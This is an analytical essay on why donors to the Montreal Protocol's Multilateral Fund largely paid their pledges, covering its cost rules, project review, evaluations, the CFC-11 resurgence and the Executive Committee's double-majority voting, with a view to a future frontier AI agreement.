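# Why the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund delivered, and what a frontier AI agreement could copy

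## The promise made in 1990 and what counts as delivery

The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol (the Fund) pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits those chemicals, agreed in London in 1990 to create the Fund, and it began work on 1 January 1991. Rich countries pay into it under a budget, called a replenishment, that the parties set every three years.

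Governments often promise money, technology or access to persuade other states to join a treaty or obey it. Such a promise does little to persuade states that doubt it will be kept. Donors to the Multilateral Fund paid most of what they had promised for three decades. An agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, might need a similar bargain between the states that lead in AI and those that do not. Whether the Fund is a useful model depends on why its donors paid and whether those reasons would hold for AI.

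### The chemicals and the treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable industrial chemicals that were once in almost every home. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012), a short history by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), lists refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, mattress foam and car dashboards among their uses. Factories cleaned metal parts with CFCs and related solvents. Halons, chemicals that also destroy ozone, protected offices and computer rooms from fire.

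In 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued in *Nature* that CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. They estimated that a single chlorine atom could break up 100,000 ozone molecules. The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet radiation, so its loss would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

Governments moved slowly at first. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts. In the same period, scientists found severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It covered eight chemicals and required developed countries to halve their CFCs and freeze their halons, by whatever methods they chose.

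The limits applied to both production and consumption, which the negotiators defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that imported all its CFCs therefore still had a limit to meet. The Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

The 1987 cuts turned out to be far too small, and the parties had two ways to go further. They can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty by a simple decision, called an adjustment, which takes effect without national ratification. To add a new chemical they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. There have been five amendments, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) sets out in order:

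- London, 1990: ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, together with the Fund.
- Copenhagen, 1992: HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons), the pesticide methyl bromide and a minor group of bromine compounds.
- Montreal, 1997: licences for imports and exports.
- Beijing, 1999: bromochloromethane and further controls on HCFCs.
- Kigali, 2016: a phase-down of HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons).

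Industry replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which still deplete ozone, and then replaced HCFCs with HFCs, which do not deplete it but strongly warm the climate. By adding HFCs, the Kigali Amendment gave an ozone treaty a climate task, which the Fund now also pays for. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, compared with 197 for each of the four earlier amendments.

### What London promised developing countries

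The negotiators of 1987 wanted every country inside the treaty, but they gave developing countries later deadlines. This was partly for fairness, since these countries had done little to cause the problem and had little money to spare for it. They also needed time to find funds and bring in new technology, as edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*, a news report on the first of those deadlines, explained.

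The arrangement is in Article 5 of the Protocol, and the countries it covers are called Article 5 parties. To qualify, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person per year at some point between the treaty's entry into force in 1989 and the start of 1999. During the grace period, an Article 5 party could increase its use. The first CFC limit was a freeze in July 1999 at the average level of 1995–1997, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Article 5 parties then had to cut CFCs by 50% by 2005 and 85% by 2007, and phase them out by 2010.

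Extra time was not enough to bring these countries in. Two years after Montreal, fewer than 10 of more than 140 developing countries had ratified. Those that stayed out had no duty to cut anything, and some had growing CFC industries. The developing countries argued that the countries responsible for the damage should pay to repair it, with money on top of ordinary aid. The developed countries worried about the size of the bill, how to calculate it, and the creation of another international institution. The two groups also disagreed over whether the help should come as grants or loans.

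The London Amendment settled these disputes after a year of talks. The donors, meaning parties outside Article 5, would pay into a fund that met the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance through grants or cheap loans. An incremental cost is what a firm or country spends to comply with the treaty beyond what it would otherwise have spent. A refrigerator maker that has to change its coolant, for example, may need new equipment, a patent licence and staff training. The Fund can pay for those, but not for the factory's ordinary running. An Executive Committee of seven Article 5 parties and seven donors would govern the Fund.

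The amendment set no overall total. The parties agree on a sum for each three-year period, starting with $240 million for 1991–1993, so donors have in effect had to renew the promise each time.

### Four measures of delivery

A donor pledges money and pays it, an agency spends it on a project, and the project ends the use of a chemical. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. The lifetime figures here come from the Multilateral Fund's summary of its results, *Pioneering environmental change*, and from its report to the 2025 meeting of the parties (Multilateral Fund, 2025).

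| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Money pledged | $5.14 billion | 1991–2025 |
| Money paid (nearest figure: total income) | $5.06 billion | to 22 May 2025 |
| Money spent | $3.90 billion | 1991–2025 |
| Chemicals eliminated | 498,605 ODP tonnes | to May 2025 |

The claim that the Fund delivered depends on donors having paid. Payment is the step that donors control, and the one a state must rely on when it joins a treaty in return for a promise. It also has the figure that is hardest to interpret. The $5.06 billion of income includes interest and miscellaneous receipts, the value of projects that donors ran themselves, and promissory notes (written undertakings to pay) that the Fund still held, so dividing income by pledges would not give a true payment rate. Interest is a minor part of the total, though. TEAP's list of past budgets shows about $87 million of it for the seven three-year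 periods that have an entry. Income could hardly have come so close to pledges if donors had defaulted on any large share of them.

Donor countries did not always pay on time. In March 1993 a British minister told Parliament that the United Kingdom had paid $4.4 million of its $13.8 million share (Hansard, 1993). It would pay the rest by the financial year 1995–96, on a schedule the Fund's managers had set to match their need for cash. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, also listed Britain, France and Italy among twelve countries that still owed some or all of their 1992 contributions. These countries were strictly in arrears, but a government that pays as the bills fall due is very different from one that abandons its commitment.

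Other early debts were more serious. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Note on the status of the Multilateral Fund*, 22% of all contributions for 1991–1996 were outstanding when much of the money for 1996 had yet to arrive. Donors owed $64.7 million for the years before 1996, and the note put expected payments on that debt at only $1.4 million. Donors have paid a high share of their contributions over the Fund's life, but their payment record was weak at the start.

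The Executive Committee must approve projects before agencies can spend what donors have paid. By 2025 it had approved $4.49 billion, of which agencies had disbursed $3.90 billion, or about three quarters of everything pledged. Some of the gap is normal, because projects take years and receive their money in instalments. But in May 2025 the Fund also had $594 million that it had not allocated. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says underspending "represents missed opportunities" (EIA 2025). At talks in July 2026, Australia and the United States argued instead that the last budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. Either way, the donors had paid, so low spending is poor evidence that they broke their promise.

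Chemical quantities also need careful reading, because an ODP tonne is a tonne weighted by its ozone-depleting potential, with the common coolant CFC-11 set at one. HCFCs do much less damage per tonne, so the 218,555 tonnes that EIA gives as the latest yearly consumption of Article 5 countries come to only 12,857 ODP tonnes. HFCs count as zero. The Fund's report lists their reduction separately, and by May 2025 projects had cut 895 of the 12,180 tonnes that the Committee had approved for phase-down.

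The Fund's projects phased out 498,605 ODP tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, more than the 488,766 expected. (The Fund has since published an undated total of 510,094.) The 498,605 figure combines 293,228 tonnes of consumption with 205,377 tonnes of production, so a tonne that a country both made and used can be counted twice. It also includes whatever national laws or cheaper substitutes would have eliminated anyway. It is good evidence that the projects did what their designers intended, but weaker evidence of how much of the phase-out the Fund's money caused.

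Donors can keep a perfect payment record by pledging less, so the size of the pledge matters even when delivery is defined by payment.

### Six explanations

Five explanations for the Fund's record are common:

1. The secretariat and the Executive Committee costed and checked projects well enough for donors to trust them with more money.
2. Donors and recipients shared control of the votes, so neither group could impose its decisions on the other.
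3. The sums were small for rich countries: the United States, the largest contributor, expected to pay about $39 million a year for 1997–1999, according to GAO's *International Environment*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress.
4. Substitutes for CFCs were available or close at hand, which kept down the cost that the Fund had to meet.
5. Chemical companies in the United States came to support the treaty, which made it easier for their government to support it and pay for it.

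The sixth is leverage. Countries that stayed outside the treaty risked losing their supplies to trade bans. Developing countries had leverage too, because the London Amendment made their ability to meet their obligations depend on the promised money and technology. If a donor had stopped paying, they would have had grounds to stop cutting their use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

Much of the expert commentary is about the success of the Protocol as a whole, not just whether donors paid. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science diplomacy foundation GESDA, collects the views of several scholars of environmental politics. One of them, Frank Biermann of Utrecht University, calls the Fund the carrot and the trade restrictions the stick, and says it is still unclear which did more. Both helped to bring countries in. But a ban on trade with countries outside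 the Protocol puts no direct pressure on a donor that has already joined, so if leverage kept donors paying, it must have come mainly from what developing countries could withhold.

### How one case can test several causes

All six conditions were present during the 1990s, so any success in that decade fits every explanation equally well. For example, many countries rushed to join after the London meeting. By the parties' next annual meeting, another 13 developing countries had joined and membership stood at 71, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The promise of money is an obvious reason, but so is the threat to trade, which grew with each new member because countries outside the agreement had one fewer supplier.

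The causes also affect one another. Adil Najam of Boston University argues in the GESDA article that the leading American and European producers saw an advantage in regulation because they could switch to substitutes faster than their competitors in countries such as India and Mexico. If Najam is right, industry supported the treaty because of the substitutes, so explanations four and five partly overlap. Cheap substitutes would also have made the sums small. Counting each of these as a separate success factor would overstate how many an imitator could copy.

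One way to separate the possible explanations is to follow the Fund through time. A feature that stayed the same cannot, on its own, explain a change. For example, donors and recipients still split the seats on the Executive Committee evenly. If donors pledge less under that arrangement than they did before, shared control is not enough to keep the money coming, although it may still be necessary. The features that did change are better candidates, such as the chemicals involved, the amount of unspent money and the American government's position.

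The other way is to compare the Fund with promises that shared some of its features but not others. According to UNEP's history, the Global Environment Facility, a larger fund for several environmental treaties, made extensive use of the Fund's work on incremental cost. So the incremental-cost rule is unlikely to explain any differences in how donors have treated the two funds. A promise that went unpaid despite a careful secretariat and an evenly split board would be strong evidence that good administration is not enough.

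Neither method is close to an experiment. There are only a few such promises, and they differ in many ways. For example, a climate fund faces costs that reach into every part of an economy, whereas CFCs came from a small number of companies. Such comparisons are better at showing that a feature was not enough by itself than at proving that it caused a promise to be kept.

The Fund's record weakened in 2025 and 2026, and this is the most useful change to study so far. The United States moved in 2025 to withdraw money. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat announced that the parties had agreed new contributions of only $360 million for 2027–2029. This was the lowest figure since the Fund's first budget. The later stages of delivery held up better. In mid-2026 the Executive Committee approved another $111 million of projects, with activities in 93 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's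 *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). The fall in pledges has more than one possible cause. American support had weakened, the Fund's work had moved from ozone towards climate, and the Fund had a large unspent balance, which gives even a willing donor a reason to pledge less.

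## How the Fund costs, approves and checks a project

Donors may have kept paying because they trusted the people who spent the money, and the Fund gave them good reasons to. Several bodies examine a project before a factory receives a grant, and most of them can stop the project or cut its budget. But much of the checking began years after donors started paying, and it later missed a serious breach of the treaty.

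### From a national office to a grant

A project usually begins in a national ozone unit, the government office that manages a country's phase-out. The unit collects yearly figures on the chemicals and prepares proposals with an international agency. The Fund supports these units in 145 countries, according to MOPAN's 2019 assessment, *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020). MOPAN is a network of 19 governments that fund international organisations.

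Many of the offices are tiny. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, cites a survey of 118 offices in which those in Africa and Latin America averaged at most two permanent staff. The parties' original list of eligible costs did not include such offices, and many industrialised countries doubted that they were worth the money. The Executive Committee funded them anyway and raised their grants by 30% in 2001.

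In principle, a country should have a country programme before it receives money for its factories. This plan describes who makes and uses the chemicals, what could replace them, how fast the country could phase them out and which laws it would need. The World Bank found in 1993 that governments were not very committed to many of the early plans. Information about substitutes was also scarce, so the cost estimates were poor.

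The government chooses an agency to work with. The World Bank, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) convert factories, while UNEP concentrates on training, information and advice. According to the Multilateral Fund, a donor can also spend up to 20% of its contribution on its own projects in developing countries. These projects go through the same review as the others.

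The World Bank passes money through local financial institutions, which takes longer to arrange but gives the country more experience running projects. UNDP and UNIDO, by contrast, have mostly chosen projects and bought equipment centrally. The Bank also asks an outside specialist for a signed opinion on each project's technology and budget. Environmental groups objected that some of these specialists had close ties to companies that made the substitutes.

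The proposal then goes to the Fund's secretariat in Montreal, which had 13 professional staff in 2019. The staff compare it with earlier decisions and look for overlap with other projects. They also remove costs that the rules do not cover, and according to Kelly this often reduces the sum requested. They cannot approve a grant themselves.

The Executive Committee approves projects, in practice by consensus. First, the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimates what developing countries need, and the parties set a three-year budget. The Committee then divides the budget into yearly amounts and agrees a business plan that covers all the agencies. Only then does it consider detailed projects.

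The Committee's refusals have caused resentment. *Squabbles thwart Third World projects*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that a meeting in Montreal had rejected two Indian projects worth $1.2 million. The magazine argued that the phase-out would keep slowing until the Fund was free of national commercial interests.

Once the Committee approves a project, UNEP transfers money to the agency in its role as the Fund's treasurer, which is separate from its project work. The World Bank advances only a small share to the local institution and tops it up after checking the institution's spending records. Agencies can make minor changes to a project and report them afterwards, but they need the Committee's approval for major ones. They must return any unspent money.

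### Calculating the incremental cost

The parties' list of incremental costs, which UNEP publishes, includes equipment, patents, royalties, training and research to adapt a technology to local conditions. It also includes compensation when a plant has to close early. Running costs, such as the higher price of a replacement chemical, count only for a transition period.

The calculation for a factory looks like this:

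> Grant = (eligible capital cost + extra running costs during the transition − savings) × locally owned share

The Committee also sets a ceiling, called a cost-effectiveness threshold, on what it will pay per kilogram of chemical in each type of factory.

Each part of the formula leaves out something donors did not want to pay for. If a new machine replaces the chemical and also makes the factory more productive, the Fund does not pay for the productivity gain. The ownership rule excludes the share of a factory that belongs to a company from a developed country. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) points out that multinational companies owned many of the factories. Without the rule, donors would have been subsidising some of their own large firms.

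Suppose a locally owned factory uses 40 tonnes of a CFC a year to make foam. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $400,000 |
| Less the part that only adds capacity | −$100,000 |
| Training and trials | $30,000 |
| More expensive foaming chemical during the transition | $100,000 |
| Less savings on materials | −$50,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$380,000** |

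The factory would give up 40,000 kilograms a year, so the project costs $9.50 per kilogram. If the threshold were $8, the Fund would pay no more than $320,000. The owner would have to pay the other $60,000 and the $100,000 for extra capacity. If a foreign company owned part of the factory, the grant could be even smaller.

According to the Transparency Partnership, running costs are the most important part of a foam factory's bill, ahead of new machines. The length of the transition period can therefore make a large difference to the grant. Running costs depend mainly on the price of the foaming chemical.

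The largest grants paid for closing chemical plants. Kelly reports that the Committee awarded China $150 million over 11 years to end the production of 45,000 tonnes of CFCs, or about $3.30 per kilogram. India's agreement was for $82 million and just over 22,000 tonnes, or about $3.70 per kilogram. The World Bank's ozone projects overall had cost roughly $4.90 per kilogram by 2004. These averages cover very different work, so they do not show that China's agreement was better value than a typical factory conversion.

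A limit on cost per kilogram favours large factories, because they can spread the price of a machine over more chemical. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* cites an early evaluation that found this bias. The Fund dealt first with big users that were easy to find, which made its early spending look efficient but left thousands of small workshops for later. The World Bank then grouped small firms into "umbrella" projects. The Committee could apply the limit to the group's average cost, so cheaper conversions offset more expensive ones.

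The incremental-cost rule allows the Fund to pay the same firm twice. Many firms replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs, which the Kigali Amendment now restricts. Under the rules UNEP sets out, these firms can receive money to convert again on the same terms as firms converting for the first time. A donor may reasonably ask why the first grant did not pay for a more lasting solution, although the treaty did not limit HFCs at the time.

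MOPAN found that staff applied the cost rules strictly and saw little room to improve them. This is the best evidence that the Fund kept its grants down. It is weaker evidence that the grants were the right size, because a firm that had to pay the rest of the cost itself might delay its conversion.

### From single factories to national limits

For its first decade, the Fund mostly approved projects one at a time. A grant could end CFC use in one factory without stopping another factory in the same country from using more. As Kelly explains, this approach did little to persuade governments to reduce national CFC use.

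The Fund also encouraged agencies to compete for large projects. From 1995, the target shares of the money for factory projects were 45% for the World Bank, 30% for UNDP and 25% for UNIDO. Several agencies often worked in the same large country without a clear leader. The Committee could penalise poor performance. For 1999, it cut UNDP's share by one percentage point, the World Bank's by two and UNIDO's by three because they had missed their targets.

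In 2001 the Committee adopted a new strategy for the years in which developing countries had limits to meet. It abolished the fixed shares and encouraged multi-year agreements covering a whole industry or country. Under these agreements, a government accepts a series of national limits and the Committee approves the total grant in principle. The money then comes in instalments, called tranches.

To receive any tranche after the first, the country must report in detail on its progress and usually also provide an independent report confirming that it has met its targets. If it has exceeded a limit, the Committee can withhold or reduce its funding. The government therefore has a reason to control the factories that receive no grant, since their use of the chemical also counts towards the national limit.

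The incentive was strongest for the largest recipients. China had received $851 million by July 2009, a third of all the Fund's money (Tieszen 2010, *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*). Tieszen argues that China improved its phase-out plans partly to get more funding.

Multi-year agreements also gave governments more freedom over how to spend their grants. Kelly warned that this would make individual projects harder to monitor. The checks now relied heavily on national figures, whose accuracy depends on how well a government knows its own industry.

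### What the evaluators found

Money was slow to arrive at first, and the agencies were slow to spend it. In 1991 the head of UNEP, Mostafa Tolba, called the slow funding response disturbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Aid for Third World Slow to Arrive*. The World Bank took a full year to prepare and review its first ozone operation, which was worth only $500,000.

The Committee responded by encouraging UNDP and UNIDO to convert factories themselves, a job it had originally given to the Bank. The Bank's share of the three agencies' allocations fell from 76% in 1991 to 36% in 1994. The Bank then sped up its own process. It moved final approval from its board to a vice-president and signed standing agreements with governments so that each new group of projects did not need another negotiation.

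The parties commissioned the *Study on the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (1995), an outside evaluation by the Danish consultancy COWIconsult, working with the Canadian firm Goss Gilroy. According to Kelly, the consultants compared the cost-effectiveness of foam, refrigeration and solvent projects and, after allowing for project size, found no significant difference between the World Bank and the two UN agencies. They also found that the review process had kept ineligible costs out of projects, which left money for other projects, and that weak government commitment to country programmes had caused expensive delays.

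The study led to a list of 21 improvements, and by 1998 the Committee had wholly or partly completed 11 of them. But some parties told Kelly that COWI's ties to the agencies had made it hard for the consultants to be critical. The study also did not review the secretariat's activities, so its praise for the review process is useful evidence about the results but weak evidence of how well the secretariat did its part.

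ICF Consulting's *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004) also covered the secretariat, the treasurer and the Committee. The evaluators considered the secretariat's monitoring of projects effective but found that agencies did not learn enough from their performance scores or from past delays. The Multilateral Fund continued to score the agencies, and its *Evaluation of the Implementation of the 2012 Business Plans* (2013) rated them on nine indicators.

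ICF International's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) drew on the secretariat's project database and interviews with officials from 16 developing countries, nine donors and all four agencies. It found that completed projects had removed slightly more of the chemicals than planned, at slightly lower cost, but had taken 31 months on average instead of the planned 20. Every developing country that reported its 2010 consumption had met the CFC deadline.

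The parties welcomed the evaluation and called the Fund "efficient and effective" in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/11*. The evaluators had also warned that the people who verified countries' results had limited access to information on the ground, and that warning looks more important in hindsight.

MOPAN's team read 64 documents, held 27 interviews and received 36 replies to a survey. It found that delays continued but had not put any country in breach of its limits. The Fund's weakest point was its evaluation work. One officer was responsible for it, and the head of the secretariat kept some control over that officer's travel and choice of consultants. The evaluation reports mostly covered whether projects had met their targets, and rarely covered the reasons.

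Much of MOPAN's evidence came from the secretariat, and its team had little time for individual project files. The team could therefore judge the Fund's procedures better than it could check whether a factory had stopped using a chemical.

### The return of CFC-11

Emissions of CFC-11 rose unexpectedly after 2012, when developing countries should already have phased it out. Atmospheric scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. MOPAN refers more cautiously to illegal production and use in "one country".

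The Fund's donors had paid China to close all its CFC plants and end production permanently. The new emissions meant that someone was making the chemical again, perhaps in reopened plants or in new ones built by illegal producers.

The Fund's checks were poorly suited to finding illegal production. An independent verifier can compare a country's figures with its licences and factory records, but an illegal producer does not appear in them. The payments for giving up CFCs were also meant to end with the phase-out, which left the Committee with little CFC money to withhold afterwards. According to MOPAN, the people running the system had assumed that a country's phase-out of a chemical would last.

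The Fund shared responsibility with the parties and the Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi, which monitor compliance with the treaty. The Fund checks the results of what it pays for. Both kinds of monitoring could miss illegal production after a project had ended.

The parties responded by asking every country to make sure its CFC-11 phase-out was "effectively sustained and enforced". They also asked the Fund's secretariat to review how countries monitored, reported and verified their use of controlled chemicals. The Executive Committee received that review in May 2019, and the Fund began a separate study of whether its results were lasting. These steps were sensible but came years after emissions had begun to rise.

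### Administration and the decision to pay

Donors were already paying most of their contributions before the Fund had a formal monitoring and evaluation system, which weakens the case that careful checking kept them paying. UNEP's *Report Of The Twelfth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1995) records a representative of the developed countries saying in August 1995 that donors had paid 86% of projected contributions. The Fund had no such system until 1997, no permanent evaluation officer until 1999 and no general policy of performance-based funding until 2001. ICF Consulting later calculated that donors had paid over 92% of agreed contributions for 1991–2003, excluding disputed amounts. Better checks may have contributed to the increase.

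The cost rules are a more plausible cause, because the secretariat was already applying them by 1995. They gave donors confidence that the Fund would not become a general budget for modernising industry in developing countries, and they kept each request small enough for donors to defend at home.

Even so, all donors dealt with the same secretariat and rules, but only some paid. The representative who gave the 86% figure said one or two developed countries had failed to pay, along with countries moving from communism to a market economy. By the end of 2003, 20 of the 51 donors still owed money. Differences in the donors' finances and politics explain this better than anything the Fund did.

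Simple administrative arrangements made it easier for willing governments to pay. Donors could use promissory notes, which the Fund cashed later on an agreed schedule. A fixed exchange-rate system helped them budget in their own currencies. ICF Consulting found that the notes and donors' own projects had led donors to pay more of what they owed, and slightly sooner. But some donors had missed payments because the treasurer had not sent them a request.

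None of these evaluators tried to find out why governments paid. ICF International interviewed nine donors in 2012, but not the United States, the largest contributor, although it had a seat on the panel that guided the study. The evidence that good administration kept costs down is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it persuaded donors to pay. Good administration probably mattered most because it gave donors no easy excuse to stop paying. A scandal over wasted grants in the 1990s would have given reluctant governments a strong argument for doing so.

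Changes in administration also do little to explain the smaller pledges of 2026. MOPAN found that the Fund's main structures had hardly changed in almost 30 years, and the system of costing and review was still in place. But slow delivery may have contributed by adding to the Fund's unspent balance when countries submitted plans late or had to wait for a tranche.

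## How donors and recipients share control

Careful costing would have given donors little protection if others could decide what to fund. On the Executive Committee, neither donors nor developing countries can outvote the other group. This may be why donors were willing to pay and developing countries to accept the Fund's conditions. But the committee seems never to have held a vote, so the effect of its voting rule is hard to prove.

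### Who sits on the committee

UNEP's *Annex V* sets out the Executive Committee's terms of reference. Article 5 parties and donors each choose seven members, and the parties endorse them at their annual meeting. Members serve for a calendar year. The chair alternates between the two groups, and the vice-chair comes from the other group. The Fund pays the travel costs of members from developing countries.

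The terms do not require a country to have paid anything before it takes a donor seat. They also do not reserve a seat for the United States, which has provided about a quarter of the Fund's money since 1991, according to E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol*. But the other donors have often chosen it. The United States sat on the first committee in 1990 and was a member again in 2013 (UNEP's *Decision XXIV/22*) and 2017 (UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/14*). It also held a seat in 2025 and 2026, when Germany and the United Kingdom had none.

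### What it takes to pass or block a decision

The committee must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, it can vote. A decision then needs the support of two-thirds of the members who vote, including a majority of the voting Article 5 members and a majority of the voting donors.

When all 14 members vote, two-thirds means ten votes, and a majority of each group means four.

| Article 5 votes in favour | Donor votes in favour | Total | Result |
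|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 11 | Passes |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, because most donors oppose it |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, because it is one vote short |

Four members of the same group, or any five members of the committee, can therefore block a decision. To block one, the United States would need the support of three other donors or any four other members.

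Most of this protection comes from the equal seats and the two-thirds requirement. Even without the separate group majorities, the seven developing countries would need votes from three donors to reach the required ten. The group majorities raise the number of donors needed to four. They change the result only when one group is unanimous and exactly three members of the other group agree with it.

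The rule counts only members who are "present and voting", so an abstention does not count as a vote against. Suppose seven developing countries and three donors support a project that the other four donors dislike. The project fails if those four vote against it, but passes by ten votes to none if they abstain.

Neither group can remove this protection on its own, because UNEP's *Annex VI* requires the same double majority to change the committee's rules of procedure, and the parties must then endorse the change.

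### The dispute behind the rule

By early 1990 most governments agreed that developing countries should receive money, but they disagreed over who should control it. The United States wanted the World Bank to run the fund. Votes at the Bank depend largely on how many shares a country holds, so rich countries would have been in charge. Developing countries wanted the parties to the Protocol to control it, and each state has one vote at the parties' meetings.

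The disagreement was sharpest in Geneva that May. According to UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990), one delegation wanted to use the World Bank's existing resources and require no new money from donors. Meadows (1990), an environmental scientist and newspaper columnist, identified the United States as the country that had refused to support the fund. Every other delegation that spoke on the issue wanted additional money and an executive committee of the parties. The World Bank's representative said the Bank could take on the work only if the money was additional.

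In a joint statement, China and the Group of 77, a negotiating bloc of developing countries, asked for grants from a fund "under the control of the Parties" and urged the dissenting delegation to reconsider.

Five weeks later, the United States accepted a dedicated fund but still wanted the World Bank to run it. The White House (1990) said its proposal included requirements on control of the fund and voting rights, but gave no details. It also insisted that the fund not set a precedent for other kinds of aid.

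The two sides still disagreed when the parties met in London at the end of June. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that a number of developing countries wanted the parties to have direct authority through an executive committee. A "major potential contributor" wanted no new bureaucracy and said the World Bank should finance the investments. Another delegation thought the Bank should only be a consultant.

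Under the agreement, the parties set the Fund's overall policies, the Executive Committee decides how to spend the money, and the World Bank is one of several agencies that carry out projects. Developing countries received half the Committee's seats but gave up the prospect of outvoting donors. Donors kept the power to block spending, though without the majority they would have had at the Bank.

Donors also needed protection when the parties set the Fund's budget. A draft of the Fund's terms from the 1990 talks, published by UNEP, would have let a two-thirds majority adopt a budget if the parties could not reach consensus. The treaty now has 198 parties, and more than 140 are developing countries. Under the draft rule, they could now supply the 132 votes needed to set the budget without any donor's support. Article 10 of the amended Protocol prevents this by also requiring a majority of donors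 and a majority of developing countries.

The parties made a similar change to the rule for tightening limits on chemicals already in the treaty. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the original rule required approval by two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. This gave the largest users great influence. The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with a majority of each group.

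That change may have mattered more to developing countries than their votes on individual projects. Tighter limits bind even the parties that voted against them. Under the new rule, developing countries as a group could at least stop the donors from imposing such limits on them.

### Why shared control might keep donors paying

A donor that pays into a common fund risks other governments spending the money on things it opposes, so it should be more willing to pay if donors can stop such spending together. Developing countries face the risk that donors may add new conditions after they have joined the treaty. They should be more willing to join if, as a group, they can block those conditions.

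DeSombre, drawing on her 1996 study with Joanne Kauffman, argues that the double majority helped convince each group that the other could not decide alone. Frank Biermann saw the arrangement as a major change from ordinary aid, and his *Financing environmental policies in the South* (1996) called the equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations".

DeSombre mainly tries to explain why both groups accepted the Fund. She notes that China joined the treaty immediately after the London agreement and that India followed in 1992. But London offered these countries money as well as votes, so their decisions do not show which mattered more. Even if the voting rule helped win acceptance, it may not be what kept donors paying for the next 30 years.

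The power to block is more useful to donors than to developing countries. Donors as a group can block spending they dislike, whereas developing countries that block a project usually lose a grant. Developing countries gain more from blocking new restrictions, such as a lower limit on project costs, but donors can respond by pledging less at the next replenishment.

The committee cannot force a donor to pay. Most donors have no vote of their own in a given year, because donors share only seven seats. If shared control reassured donors without a seat, it was because they trusted fellow donors to protect their interests.

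### How the committee used its power

The committee showed early on that it would not approve every request. In April 1991, Eileen Claussen of the US Environmental Protection Agency told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that some of the agencies' requests were so vague that the committee would be "very foolish to fund them". She said $3.5 million of World Bank proposals appeared to meet the committee's criteria. According to DeSombre, the committee rejected all the agencies' work programmes at its third meeting that year because they were confusing and overlapped.

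The United States was paying into the Fund at the same time. Claussen said it had contributed $1 million of the $13.5 million it owed for the year and expected to deposit another $5 million that day. We would expect this if having a say over spending made donors more willing to pay, but it is only one example, and the American government had other reasons to support the Fund.

Developing countries also accepted rules that limited their own grants. In 1996, DeSombre writes, China applied for money to convert one halon plant while building others. The treaty did not forbid this, but the committee refused such funding. The committee also required countries to show that their overall use of a chemical was falling before they could receive money to close or convert a factory that made it. Plants built after mid-1995 were not eligible.

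If the committee made these decisions by consensus, its developing-country members at least did not object. They may have trusted a process in which they had half the seats. But other developing countries also had a financial reason to agree, because grants for China's new plants would have left less money for them.

Developing countries held half the seats on the Fund's committee, but complaints about donor power continued. In 1994 Down To Earth blamed delays on the donors' control over money and reported that most of the $250 million the Fund had approved was unused. Even with an equal vote, a developing country could wait years for its money. This does not prove that donors were obstructing projects, because slow agencies caused some of the delay.

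### Decisions without votes

The Executive Committee held no votes in at least its first 14 years. There is no sign that it has voted since, but proving that would require a complete record of its meetings.

The parties as a whole have also avoided voting, and a dispute in 2025 and 2026 over a seat on the Implementation Committee tested how far they would go to avoid it. The committee reviews whether countries are obeying the treaty and does not control the Fund. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) describes how the dispute began. Five Central Asian countries said that some members of the Eastern European regional group were trying to exclude them. The group did not agree on a candidate, so Czechia nominated itself, and Russia objected.

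The parties let Kazakhstan nominate itself for the Executive Committee unopposed, but they argued past midnight over whether to let Czechia do the same. They could not agree, so they postponed the decision to a special meeting eight months later.

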